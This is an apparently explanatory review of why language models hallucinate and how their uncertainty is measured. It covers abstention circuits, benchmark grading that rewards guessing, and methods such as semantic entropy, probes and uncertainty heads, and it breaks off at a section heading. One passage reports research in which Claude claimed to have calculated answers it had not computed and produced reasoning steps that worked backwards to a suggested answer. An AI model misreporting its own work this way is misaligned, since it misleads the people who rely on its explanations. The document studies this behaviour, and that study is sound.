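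To find out why, the researchers gave each component of the network a dial from 0 to 1 and adjusted the dials to raise the margin for answerable questions and lower it for unanswerable ones. They then pushed all the dials towards 1, and in a separate run towards 0. Components whose dials resisted the push matter to the decision, and they made up a median of 5.2% of the network. Components that promote answering tend to act in earlier layers. Those that promote abstaining act later and are often too weak to reverse the result.

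Strengthening the abstention components up to threefold cut the rate of answers to unanswerable questions from 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised the rate of needless abstentions from 32.0% to 41.5%. A small classifier using all these components did better than either adjustment. It was correct in 81.4% of cases, compared with 69.2% for the sign of the margin, and cut the rate of needless abstentions to 12.7%. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of about 0.53 on this task, barely better than chance.

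Nguyen and colleagues call the problem a failure of control, not of knowledge. That fits their questions, which have no answers for training data to supply. It fits birthdays less well, because the model could have learned those, and the researchers did not study wrong answers to answerable questions. Their account also differs from Anthropic's. In Claude, abstention was the default and familiarity suppressed it, whereas in the open-weight models the push to answer built up first and abstention came as a late correction. The two studies used different models, questions and methods, so both accounts may be right about the models they describe.

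When a model hallucinates by relying on an association from its training, it may have no internal signal that the answer is wrong. Cheang, Chan and colleagues argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that the model's internal processing in these cases resembles the recall of a true fact. This would explain why a model can name Rowling as a publisher with no sign of doubt.

### Why guessing pays

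Developers choose between models partly by their scores on standard tests, and most of these tests mark each answer right or wrong. Kalai and colleagues argue that this grading teaches models to guess.

Suppose a model's best answer has a probability p of being right. A right answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer or an abstention earns 0. Guessing then earns p points on average, so it is better than abstaining whenever p is above zero. Even a birthday picked at random has an expected score of 1/365.

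A penalty for errors changes this. If a wrong answer costs L points, the average score for guessing is:

p × 1 − (1 − p) × L

Abstaining still earns 0, so guessing pays only if p − L + pL > 0. Moving L to the other side gives p(1 + L) > L, and dividing by 1 + L gives the threshold t:

p > t = L/(1 + L)

If a correct answer earns 1 point and abstaining earns 0, a penalty of 1 point for errors makes guessing worthwhile above 50% confidence, a penalty of 3 above 75%, and a penalty of 9 above 90%. Awarding t points for abstaining, with no penalty for errors, also sets the threshold at t, since guessing must then earn more than t on average.

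Kalai and colleagues looked at ten influential tests and found that only one, WildBench, gave even minimal credit for expressing uncertainty. WildBench's instructions set a ten-point scale on which "I don't know" might earn 3 or 4 points because it doesn't help the user, while a fair answer with some hallucinations earns 5 or 6.

They propose an *open rubric*, which states the scoring rule in the question so that the model can adjust. A comparison of two OpenAI models on the 4,326 SimpleQA questions shows how much this can matter:

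| Model | Prompt | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | Question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | Question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | Told that abstaining earns nothing | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | Told that abstaining earns nothing | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

When the prompt contains only the question, o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, even though it makes almost four times as many errors. GPT-5-mini has the higher accuracy when the prompt also says that abstaining scores zero.

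The change in GPT-5-mini also tests the claim about gaps. Its weights were the same in both conditions, so it lacked the same facts, but its errors rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. With the instruction, it attempted roughly another 62% of the questions and its right answers rose by less than 6 percentage points, so only about 9% of the extra guesses were right. The rest were wrong because the model lacked the knowledge, but it made them because of the instruction. It had been right to abstain on most of these questions before.

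The main experiment returned to the four leading models and the two-answer consistency check described earlier. The table shows average scores per question when a wrong answer costs 1 point:

| Model | Penalty not stated, one answer | Penalty stated, one answer | Penalty stated, after the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
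| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Under accuracy grading, the check lowers every model's score because it also withholds some right answers. This gives a developer who wants to top a leaderboard a reason not to use it. With a stated penalty, the check raises every score. Even without the check, stating the penalty helps, especially for Grok 4 and GPT-5, because the models then decline to answer more often.

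The check also did better when the prompt stated a penalty of zero, but that comparison is less informative. Abstaining would have been pointless at that penalty, so the researchers replaced the check with a step that picks the better of two answers.

Telling the models how they would be graded was not enough to fix their overconfidence. With penalties of 3 and 9 points for wrong answers, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have scored higher by declining every question. A negative score with a penalty of 3 means that fewer than three quarters of the attempted answers were right, although the prompt had told the models to answer only if they were more than 75% sure.

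The experiment shows that accuracy grading penalises caution and that models respond to stated rules. It doesn't show that past grading caused models to guess, since the researchers changed the prompts and not the training. Training models with rewards for abstention would test this more directly. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that open rubrics also have a practical limit, because users rarely say how sure they want an answer to be.

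### Errors of reasoning and design

A model can also have the facts and fail to use them properly. This failure accounted for nearly all the wrong outputs that *HalluGuard* counted on mathematics problems. The prompt for the car wash question also includes every fact needed to answer it.

Sometimes the design of the model makes the right answer impossible. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with *trigram* models, an old type of language model that predicts each word from the two before it. Consider two sentences to complete:

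- "She lost it and was completely out of …"
- "He lost it and was completely out of …"

One sentence should end "out of her mind" and the other "out of his mind". A trigram model predicts the pronoun from only the two words before it, "out of", so it must give "her mind" the same probability, q, in both sentences. It is then wrong with probability 1 − q on the first and q on the second, which averages to exactly one half however much text it is trained on.

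Modern models can take much longer passages into account, but they process tokens instead of letters. This makes them poorly suited to counting the letters in a word, even if the word appears thousands of times, correctly spelled, in their training text.

The trigram example also shows that an error caused by a model's design needn't be confident. If the two sentences are equally common in the training text, the model will learn to give each ending a probability of 50%, and a second sample will often disagree with the first. If 99% of the sentences begin with "He", the model will give "his mind" a probability of 99% in both cases, and it will consistently make the same mistake in sentences that begin with "She". As with Murakami and Fosse, the imbalance produces the confidence, but here the model can't use the first word of the sentence, which would correct the error.

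Reasoning errors can also come with false explanations. Anthropic asked Claude for the square root of 0.64 and found internal features for an intermediate step, the square root of 64. When asked for the cosine of a large number, which it could not easily calculate, Claude sometimes claimed to have calculated its answer, but the researchers found no evidence of a calculation inside the model. When the prompt suggested an answer, Claude sometimes worked backwards and produced steps that led to it. The researchers' tools could have missed a calculation, but if they didn't, the written reasoning was itself a hallucination, and it probably would have made the answer more convincing to a reader.

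### How much of the causal claim survives

A model's gaps stay the same as long as its weights do, but its rate of false answers can still vary widely, so gaps can't be the only cause of that variation. GPT-5-mini made more than three times as many errors when instructed to guess. More reasoning removed about three quarters of Claude Sonnet 4.6's errors on the questions about scientists. When a child asked for help, Mistral misidentified the publisher of Harry Potter, which it could otherwise name correctly.

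But most factual errors in these experiments would probably not have happened if the model had learned the fact well. When small models answered trivia questions, at most about a tenth of their errors were on facts they reliably knew. GPT-5-mini's extra guesses were wrong about nine times out of ten because it mostly did not know the answers. The claim that gaps cause *errors* is sound for obscure facts, but not for mathematics or everyday reasoning, where other failures cause most errors.

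The claim that gaps make errors confident is harder to defend. Confident wording depends largely on the prompt and on how developers train and grade the model, since the same model will often decline the same question if the prompt allows it. High probability seems to depend more on whether the model strongly associates the question with one wrong answer. A gap may leave room for that association, but the model that named Rowling as a publisher had no such gap.

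## How a model's uncertainty is measured

A good measurement of uncertainty should reveal when a gap in the training data has spread a model's probability over several answers. Researchers have proposed dozens of measurements. Some use the probabilities the model already computes, some compare several answers to the same question, and some ask the model about its own answer. Others use a small extra program trained to recognise errors from the model's internal activity.

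The methods a developer can use often depend on their access to the model. Anyone can collect a chatbot's answers, but many commercial services hide the token probabilities, and only someone who runs the model can read its internal state.

### Token probabilities

The simplest score is the product of the answer's token probabilities. The model has already computed these probabilities, so the score takes almost no extra computation, but it measures the probability of only one wording of the answer.

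Suppose a model has a 90% chance of naming Jon Fosse when asked who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature. It writes "Jon Fosse" 40% of the time, "It was Jon Fosse" 30% of the time and "The Norwegian writer Jon Fosse" 20% of the time. If each answer is scored by the probability of its exact wording, none of them scores above 40%, even though they all name the same person.

Length lowers the score too, because every extra token multiplies it by a number below one. If each token has a probability of 90%, a two-token answer scores 81% and a ten-token answer 35%. Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, point out that this penalises a long answer compared with a short one that means the same. The usual correction is to take the geometric mean of the n token probabilities:

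score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Both answers now score 90%. But the mean can hide a low probability on the one token that matters, as in the earlier example of the film director's name. Using the lowest token probability instead would avoid this but would also flag harmless word choices, such as Barolo's "participants".

A method called claim-conditioned probability tries to separate a model's uncertainty about facts from its uncertainty about wording. It replaces tokens in a claim with the model's most likely alternatives and checks whether the meaning changes. Replacing "writer" with "author" therefore adds little to the measured uncertainty, while replacing "Fosse" with "Murakami" adds a lot.

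Very short answers leave little choice of wording, and few methods measure their uncertainty better than the plain probability does. Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, found that it was the best or second-best method for both models they tested on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. They criticise earlier studies for leaving this score out of their comparisons.

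### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy deals with wording by comparing what several answers mean. The best-known version comes from Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, published in *Nature*. It has three steps:

1. *Sample.* Ask the model the same question about ten times, at a temperature of 1.
2. *Group by meaning.* Put two answers in the same group if each entails the other, so that neither could be true without the other. "Jon Fosse" and "It was Fosse" belong together. "A Norwegian" follows from "Jon Fosse", but "Jon Fosse" doesn't follow from "a Norwegian", so that answer gets its own group. A language model judges the entailment.
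3. *Compute the entropy.* Let p be the share of answers in each group, and add up over the groups:

semantic entropy = −Σ p log p

With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*. If seven answers name Fosse, two name Murakami and one names a third writer, the entropy is:

−(0.7 log 0.7 + 0.2 log 0.2 + 0.1 log 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats

Ten answers with ten different meanings would have an entropy of log 10, or 2.30 nats, the highest possible value for ten samples. If all ten agree, there is one group with p = 1, and the entropy is zero. Ten answers that all wrongly name Murakami therefore have the same entropy as ten that correctly name Fosse.

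This version only counts answers, so it needs only text. Another version weights the groups by token probabilities, and Farquhar and colleagues found that the two performed about equally well. Bouchard and Chauhan convert the entropy into a confidence score from 0 to 1 by dividing it by its maximum and subtracting the result from 1. In the example, the score is 1 − 0.80/2.30, or 0.65.

Semantic entropy measures a model's uncertainty about a question as a whole. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this kind of score from one that applies to a particular answer. In the example, a user who receives "Murakami" and one who receives "Fosse" would both see 0.80 nats, although the model gives one answer far more often. Semantic entropy therefore helps a developer decide whether the model should answer,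 but not which answer it should give.

The main extra computation is generating ten answers instead of one. The method also compares each new answer with one member of every existing group. That takes nine comparisons if all ten answers agree and 45 if they all differ, and each comparison checks entailment in both directions.

Grouping can also go wrong. Farquhar and colleagues asked Llama 2 when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some answers were "1998" and others were "1 October 1998". All were correct, but the method put them in separate groups and so rated the model as uncertain.

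### What the 2024 experiments found, and what came later

Farquhar and colleagues tried to detect only hallucinations that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random numbers used for sampling. For example, when asked repeatedly what the protein STARD10 does, Llama 2 described a different function each time and never the correct one, transporting lipids. The researchers excluded errors that a model repeats because its training text was wrong, as well as systematic failures of reasoning.

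The researchers tested six models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families on five sets of questions, including trivia, life sciences and school mathematics. Some sets come with passages that contain the answers, but the researchers withheld these because the models would otherwise have made too few errors to study. Semantic entropy achieved an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy computed over exact wordings, 0.69 for a correctness probe, and 0.70 for asking the model whether its answer was true.

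These figures count every wrong answer, including repeated errors that semantic entropy cannot catch, so the method probably performed better on arbitrary errors alone. Farquhar and colleagues also concluded that arbitrary errors must be a large share of the total, because semantic entropy did better than a probe that can detect other kinds of error as well. But their probe was a simple classifier trained on only 400 examples per question set. Kang and colleagues later found that a more elaborate probe did better than semantic entropy on trivia questions, which weakens this argument.

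Later results are mixed. Semantic entropy was barely better than guessing in the two earlier experiments with unanswerable questions and pairs of similar scientists. Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez (2025), in *The Map of Misbelief*, tested six open-weight models and found that semantic entropy detected errors about the world but generally failed when an answer contradicted a text supplied by the user. One likely reason is that a model can ignore the text consistently. If the text says that Google was founded in 2001, but the model answers 1998 every time because it learned that date in training, the entropy is zero. A score based on how much the model draws on the supplied text did better.

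*Robust Uncertainty Quantification for Factual Generation of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yang and Zhou, 2026) reports that the usual methods work mainly on conventional questions and lose accuracy on unusual or adversarial ones. These findings don't contradict the 2024 results, but they mean that the 0.79 figure depends on how many of the errors in a test are arbitrary.

### Uncertainty that comes from the question

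The question "Who won the Nobel Prize in Literature?" has more than a hundred correct answers if it doesn't specify a year. A model that has learned every winner might give ten different correct names in ten samples, and the semantic entropy would still be at its maximum.

*Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from the question itself, through ambiguity or chance. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and more data could remove it. Only epistemic uncertainty points to a gap in training, but Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that semantic entropy combines the two.

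In principle, developers could separate them by training several models and comparing their answers:

total uncertainty = average entropy of each model's answers + disagreement between the models

Total uncertainty is the entropy of the models' averaged probabilities. Suppose one model gives Fosse a probability of 100% and another gives Murakami 100%. The average is 50% for each writer, which has an entropy of 0.69 nats. Each model alone has an entropy of zero, so all of the uncertainty comes from disagreement, and the formula counts it as epistemic. If both models instead give each writer 50%, the total is again 0.69 nats, but the models agree, so the formula counts all of it as aleatoric.

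Kang and colleagues point out that training even one large language model is so expensive that this method is rarely practical. The method could also mislabel the gaps that matter most here. If several models all lack a chemist's birthday and each assigns equal probability to every day of the year, their predictions will match. The formula would then classify their uncertainty as aleatoric, although a single document stating her birthday could remove it.

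### Asking the model about its own answer

Another approach is to show the model its answer and ask whether it is true. The score, called P(True), is the probability that the model gives to the reply "True". Farquhar and colleagues also put the other sampled answers in the prompt, along with up to 20 solved examples. Without these additions, the model only has to generate one short extra reply.

The method's success depends heavily on the model. Vashurin and colleagues found it mostly no better than chance for two base models with 7 and 12 billion weights. On school mathematics, Kang and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.65 for Llama 3 8B and 0.83 for GPT-4o-mini. Mathematics may suit the method because a capable model can check a calculation by redoing it, but a model that never learned someone's birthday has nothing to check its guess against.

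A developer can also ask the model to report its confidence as a percentage, which requires only the model's text output. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, describe several ways to do this. The model can reason before it gives the number, or list several candidate answers with a percentage for each. In a stricter version, the list must include "none of the above" and the percentages must add up to 100%. For the Nobel question, a model might report 60% for Fosse, 25% for Murakami and 15% for anyone else. Listing the alternatives can reduce overconfidence, because a model that gives 95% to one name has only 5% left for the rest.

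This method's weakness is that the model generates the percentage as text, just as it generates the answer. Wang and Zhang warn that the percentage may reflect a learned style of communication rather than how likely the answer is to be right. A model could easily generate "95%" for a name that appears in only three of ten samples.

### Correctness probes

As a model processes text, it represents each token as a list of thousands of numbers, called a *hidden state*. A correctness probe looks for patterns in these numbers that differ between right and wrong answers. To build one, developers ask the model many questions with known answers, save a hidden state for each reply, and label the reply right or wrong. They then train a small classifier on these examples. The simplest kind computes:

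probability of being right = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the hidden state, w holds one learned weight for each number in h, and b is a learned constant. The function σ converts the total into a value between 0 and 1.

A trained probe needs no extra samples and adds almost no computation. However, developers need labelled answers and access to the model's internals, and they have to train a new probe for each model.

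A probe might catch even errors that a model repeats every time, because it doesn't have to measure uncertainty. But it can also score well by recognising a question's topic instead of whether the answer is correct. Suppose a model answers most film questions correctly and most chemistry questions incorrectly. A probe that only recognises chemistry will look accurate on a mixture of the two but will be useless on a test made up only of chemistry. Farquhar and colleagues found that their probe did worse when its training and test questions came from different datasets.

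Some researchers train probes to predict semantic entropy instead of correctness, as Kang and colleagues describe. Training such a probe doesn't require known correct answers, and the probe estimates uncertainty from one sample instead of ten. But when a model gives the same wrong answer every time, the entropy in the training examples is zero, so the probe learns to give such errors a low uncertainty score.

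### Uncertainty heads

*A Head to Predict and a Head to Question* (Shelmanov, Fadeeva and colleagues, EMNLP 2025) presents the *uncertainty head*, which is similar to the probe but larger. It is a neural network of the same general type as the language model, but with only one or two main layers. It assesses individual claims within a longer text, such as the number of Grammy Awards in a biography of Madonna.

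For each token, the head receives the probabilities of the most likely tokens at that position and the *attention weights*, which determine how much the model draws on each earlier token. Attention weights for only the one to five preceding tokens were enough. The head marks the tokens that belong to the claim, processes them along with the rest of the text, and outputs the probability that the claim is false. The language model's parameters stay frozen, so its answers don't change.

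The researchers left out hidden states because they carry a lot of information about the topic. Heads that used hidden states began to memorise their training examples after one to three passes through the data, while heads that used attention could often train for ten passes without memorising them.

To get labels, researchers had the language model respond to 3,300 requests for biographies. GPT-4o then split the responses into claims and judged each one, at a cost of about $100 per model. The finished head adds about 5% to the time it takes to generate an answer.

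Shelmanov and colleagues scored the methods with PR-AUC, which is roughly the share of flagged claims that are false, averaged over different thresholds for flagging. Random flagging gets a score equal to the share of all claims that are false, so a result means little without that baseline. The table shows results for Mistral 7B with a head trained only on biographies.

| Topic | Random flagging | Best method without training | Uncertainty head |
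|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Cities | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| Films | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| Inventions | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| Books | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| Artworks | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| Landmarks | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| Events | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.37 |

The head did better than every untrained method on all eight topics, but it lost some accuracy outside its training topic. It covered 52% of the distance between random flagging and a perfect score for biographies, and 25% to 41% for the other topics.

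Two features of the experiment may inflate the head's score. All eight topics call for the same kind of text, an encyclopaedic description of something famous, so they are not a demanding test of how well the head generalises. GPT-4o also labelled both the training claims and the test claims, and it agreed with human labels only about 90% of the time. The head could therefore score higher by learning GPT-4o's habitual mistakes, which untrained methods cannot do.

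### Comparing the methods

The methods place very different demands on a developer:

| Method | What it needs | Extra cost per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Token probabilities | Almost none |
| Semantic entropy | About ten sampled answers and a model to judge entailment | About ten more answers, plus the comparisons |
| P(True) | A follow-up question and usually token probabilities | One short reply, or more with sampled answers in the prompt |
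| Reported percentage | Text only | A few tokens, or more with reasoning |
| Correctness probe | Hidden states and labelled answers | Almost none after training |
| Uncertainty head | Attention weights, token probabilities and labelled claims | About 5% more time |

Kang and colleagues compared 16 methods on two models, using 1,000 trivia questions, 1,000 school mathematics problems and a set of requests for biographies. This table gives the AUROC for six of the methods. MARS is a token-probability score that gives more weight to the tokens that carry the answer. SAPLMA is a correctness probe, and LARS is a small network trained on labelled answers and their token probabilities.

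| Method | Llama 3 8B: trivia | Mathematics | Biographies | GPT-4o-mini: trivia | Mathematics | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MARS | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| P(True) | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Reported percentage | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| SAPLMA | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.65 | – | – | – |
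| LARS | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.64 |

The methods trained on labelled answers did best on the short questions, but their advantage disappeared on biographies. Asking the model for a percentage worked best there for both models, though it did worst on mathematics. SAPLMA has no results for GPT-4o-mini because OpenAI does not give access to that model's hidden states.

Wang and Zhang tested 24 text-only methods of measuring uncertainty on four models and four sets of questions. No method was best in every case, but those that combined several signals did well under most conditions.

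In *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?*, Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard (2026) combined many methods by training classifiers on their scores, using four models from the Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4o families. The best combination had a higher AUROC than the best single method in 30 of 32 settings, and as few as 100 labelled answers could be enough to gain an advantage. On programming problems, though, the improvement was only 0.01 to 0.02. The comparison slightly understates the benefit, because the researchers picked the best single method using the test results, which a developer wouldn't have in advance.

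Combinations that used only sampled text were nearly as good as those with access to everything, while those that used only the token probabilities of a single answer added little. Most of the useful information therefore seems to come from comparing several answers, which also takes the most computation.

A combination of methods trained on one set of questions usually still worked on a related set, such as a second set of mathematics problems, and it did better than the best single method in 23 of 28 such cases. But the methods' rankings vary so much between tasks that developers should test a method on a sample of the questions their users ask.

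### How grading can inflate a score

All these results depend on a person, or more often a program, judging which answers were right. If the grader makes random mistakes, right and wrong answers become harder to tell apart, and the AUROC tends to move towards 0.5. If its mistakes correlate with the uncertainty score, the AUROC can rise instead.

An older grading method counts the words an answer shares with a reference answer. Suppose the reference is "Jon Fosse". The reply "The 2023 prize went to the Norwegian author Jon Fosse" is correct, but only two of its ten words match, so a common formula for word overlap gives it 0.33 out of 1. A grader that requires 0.5 marks it wrong. The reply also has a low token probability because it is long, so token probability appears to have detected an error.

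The effect can be large. If half of 100 answers are short and half are long, with 80% correct in each half, a score based only on how short an answer is can't separate correct answers from wrong ones, and its true AUROC is 0.5. If the grader then marks every long answer wrong, it counts 40 answers as right, all of them short, and 60 as wrong, 50 of them long. The score's measured AUROC rises to 0.92.

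Vashurin and colleagues found that one variant of token probability did strikingly well at spotting poor summaries when the summaries were graded by word overlap, and they suspect that the grading was responsible. They also note that word overlap can miss a negation. For example, "Jon Fosse did not win" shares most of its words with "Jon Fosse did win".

Most recent studies use a language model as the grader, which avoids much of this problem, but the model's grades need checking. Chauhan and colleagues had two people grade 400 short answers without seeing the model's grades. The two people agreed with each other 97.5% of the time, and the model's grades matched one person's 98.8% of the time and the other's 96.2%. For short answers with a clear reference answer, a model grader seems about as reliable as a person.

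### From short answers to long ones

A single uncertainty score isn't very useful for a whole biography, because the biography may give the right birthplace but the wrong date of birth. Sampling ten biographies of the same person and comparing them as wholes also works poorly, because one may describe the person's family and another their career.

Farquhar and colleagues therefore split the text into separate claims. For each claim, a language model writes questions that the claim would answer. If a biography says that a woman was born in Oslo, for instance, the question might be "Where was she born?" The original model answers each question three more times, and the program computes the semantic entropy of these answers together with the claim. In a test with GPT-4, this method detected false claims better than asking the model about each claim directly, but the test covered only 150 claims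 about 21 people.

The number of extra replies needed to check a text grows quickly with the number of claims. The long texts that Chauhan and colleagues studied contained about 32 claims each, so asking one question per claim and sampling three new answers per question would take about 96 extra replies per text. Their method instead sampled ten whole texts and checked which ones supported each claim, which takes fewer replies but many more comparisons.

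The methods are also less accurate on some tasks than on others. In Kang and colleagues' comparison, every method had an AUROC between 0.63 and 0.72 on biographies, while the best reached 0.86 on trivia. Chauhan and colleagues' combinations reached 0.90 on one set of mathematics problems, but only about 0.7 for GPT-4o's claims about the world's largest rivers.

Answer length affects some uncertainty measures more than others. Vashurin and colleagues grouped answers by length and tested how well each measure identified the poor ones, on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. Plain probability scored 0.71 on answers of one or two characters but only 0.26 on those longer than 210 characters. A measure based on how far sampled answers support one another hardly changed, scoring 0.64 on the shortest answers and 0.63 on the longest. Length may not be the only reason for the difference, since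 the shortest answers came mainly from multiple-choice questions and the longest from tasks such as mathematics and summarising. Still, a developer who chose a method by its results on one-word answers could easily end up with one of the worst for long texts.

### Other languages

Researchers have developed and tested most of these methods in English. Shelmanov and colleagues trained an uncertainty head for Gemma 2 9B on English biographies and then tested it on biographies in Russian, Chinese and German. Its scores in these languages were 36% to 43% of the way from random flagging to a perfect score, compared with 37% in English. Changing the language seems to have mattered less than changing the topic did for Mistral.

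*CrossHallu* (Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman, 2026) found much greater losses. It trained detectors on the internal states of six models answering questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, in English and in Arabic translation. On the Arabic questions, detectors trained in Arabic had AUROCs from 0.65 to 0.79, while those trained in English ranged from 0.43 to 0.78. The detector's training language made almost no difference for Phi-4-mini. For SILMA, a model optimised for Arabic, training the detector in English instead of Arabic lowered the AUROC from 0.79 to 0.43, which is worse than guessing. The test had fewer than 200 questions, so small differences between models mean little, but chance is unlikely to explain a fall as large as SILMA's.

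Even methods that need no training, and so don't depend on English examples, perform differently across languages. Vashurin and colleagues tested Jais 13B, a model for Arabic and English, on biographies in both. Claim-conditioned probability had an AUROC of 0.68 in English and 0.73 in Arabic, while the plain probability of a claim had 0.65 in English and 0.60 in Arabic. GPT-4's grading was less reliable in Arabic, where it agreed with human judgements on 89% of claims, compared with 98% in English.

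## Errors that a model repeats consistently

Semantic entropy and the other sampling methods miss a *consistent error*, a wrong answer that the model gives in nearly every sample. To catch one, a developer needs information beyond the answers themselves, which might come from the model's internal state, other models or the training text.

### Why asking again doesn't help

Uncertainty about the next roll of a fair die is aleatoric, because no training data could improve on a probability of one sixth for each number. A single document could supply the chemist's unrecorded birthday, so uncertainty about that date is epistemic.

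A model that never saw a document containing the date it is asked for gives different dates across samples, so sampling can show that it is unsure. A model that wrongly names the Great Wall ten times out of ten also lacks knowledge that better data could supply, but sampling doesn't reveal this because its answers don't vary.

Taking more samples doesn't show whether an answer that a model repeats is correct. If a model gives a wrong answer a probability of 99%, ten samples will all agree about 90% of the time. A thousand samples would include about ten with other answers and give a more precise estimate of the 99%, but the expected counts would be the same if the repeated answer were right.

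According to *Semantic Energy* (2025), entropy accurately represents real uncertainty only if the training text matches the world and the model has learned the text's distribution without bias. The first condition fails in the Great Wall error because the training text repeats a falsehood. The second fails in the Murakami error because the training text names Fosse as the winner, but the model doesn't reproduce that.

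In *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) found that sampling 20 answers to each trivia question instead of 5 raised a consistency score's AUROC, averaged over five models, only from 0.74 to 0.77.

The share of errors that are consistent varies widely. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) checked nine errors by a DeepSeek model and eight by Claude Sonnet against three further answers each. Four of the DeepSeek errors and two of the Sonnet errors recurred in all three answers, including a false claim about where the ambulance originated. *The Detectability Gap* (Darshan, A and colleagues, 2026) sorted errors by how far a model's sampled answers agreed. High-agreement errors made up 16% to 77% of the total, depending on the model. The same question often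 fell into different groups for different models, which gives some hope that one model could expose another's consistent errors.

### The argument that these methods only cluster

Chen, Da and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that most uncertainty methods for language models are forms of *clustering*, which means sorting items into groups by similarity without labelled examples. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

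1. *Semantic entropy clusters answers.* It groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how concentrated they are in one group.
2. *Graph-based methods cluster answers too.* They score the similarity of every pair of sampled answers and use the scores to estimate the number of separate meanings.
3. *P(True) clusters internal states.* When a model judges whether its own answer is true, it in effect checks whether the answer falls in a high-confidence region of its internal states.
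4. *Clustering can't establish truth.* It measures how tightly items group together, not whether a group matches anything in the world.
5. *Conclusion.* These methods measure consistency instead of correctness, so they can't distinguish a consistent error from a consistent right answer.

The mathematics supports the second premise. A common graph-based score is:

U = Σ max(0, 1 − λₖ)

The λₖ are the eigenvalues of the normalised graph Laplacian, a matrix that records the similarities. If two answers have a similarity of 1 when they mean the same and 0 otherwise, U is the number of different meanings. U is 3 if seven answers name Fosse, two name Murakami and one names a third writer. It is 1 if all ten name the same writer, whether that is Fosse or Murakami.

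The third premise is weaker. As evidence, Chen and colleagues plot the internal states of one model and show that answers with high and low P(True) scores occupy different regions. But the model computes the score from those states, so the two groups would probably separate whether or not the score tracked the truth. The same would be true of a correctness probe, and Chen and colleagues accept that their argument does not cover probes, because probes learn from answers labelled right or wrong.

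They also exclude ensembles, which compare several models, and plain token probabilities, which involve no clustering. But token probabilities would miss the Great Wall error just as semantic entropy does, so the weakness comes from relying on a single model's own output rather than from clustering.

Consistency is more useful than the comparison with clustering suggests, although the conclusion holds for consistent errors. A tight cluster of arbitrary items may mean nothing, but a language model learns its answers from text that is often accurate, so its consistent answers are right more often than its inconsistent ones. That is why semantic entropy did well in the 2024 experiments, and why asking each question twice removed many wrong answers to SimpleQA.

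Chen and colleagues reply that good average results mostly reflect easy cases, in which the model gives wrong answers with low confidence, and that the most dangerous errors still pass the check. This is a good reason to add another check for high-stakes questions, but not to drop one that catches many errors with little effort.

Another objection is that uncertainty methods should measure how confident a model is. If training has made a model confident in a falsehood, an accurate measurement should show high confidence, and the fault lies with the model. Chen and colleagues answer that a safety check has to separate right answers from wrong ones, and that researchers already judge uncertainty methods by whether they do this. The two positions don't really conflict, because a measurement can describe the model accurately and still fail as a safety check.

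Chen and colleagues also found that the methods disagree about which answers are doubtful. For each method, they flagged the 10% of answers to a set of science questions that it rated most uncertain. For each pair of methods, they calculated what share of the answers flagged for at least one were flagged for both. The share was 8% for semantic entropy and P(True), 13% for semantic entropy and the graph-based score, and 22% for the graph-based score and P(True).

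A value of 0.08 means that the two methods shared about 15% of their flagged answers, compared with 10% by chance. For the most uncertain 30% of answers, the methods shared 37% to 58%, compared with 30% by chance. These figures cover only one model and one set of questions. They are also hard to reconcile with the claim that the methods all do the same thing, because three versions of one measurement should flag similar answers. If the disagreement isn't just noise, it helps explain why combining methods usually works better than using one alone.

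To test methods on the errors that matter most, Chen and colleagues propose counting how many errors a method catches while raising false alarms on fewer than 0.1% of right answers. This test doesn't isolate consistent errors, because such a strict limit allows a method to flag only the most uncertain answers, and consistent errors are among the least uncertain. Chen and colleagues also suggest calculating AUROC only on the answers that a method rates least uncertain, which tests more directly whether it can detect consistent errors.

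### Adding a correctness probe

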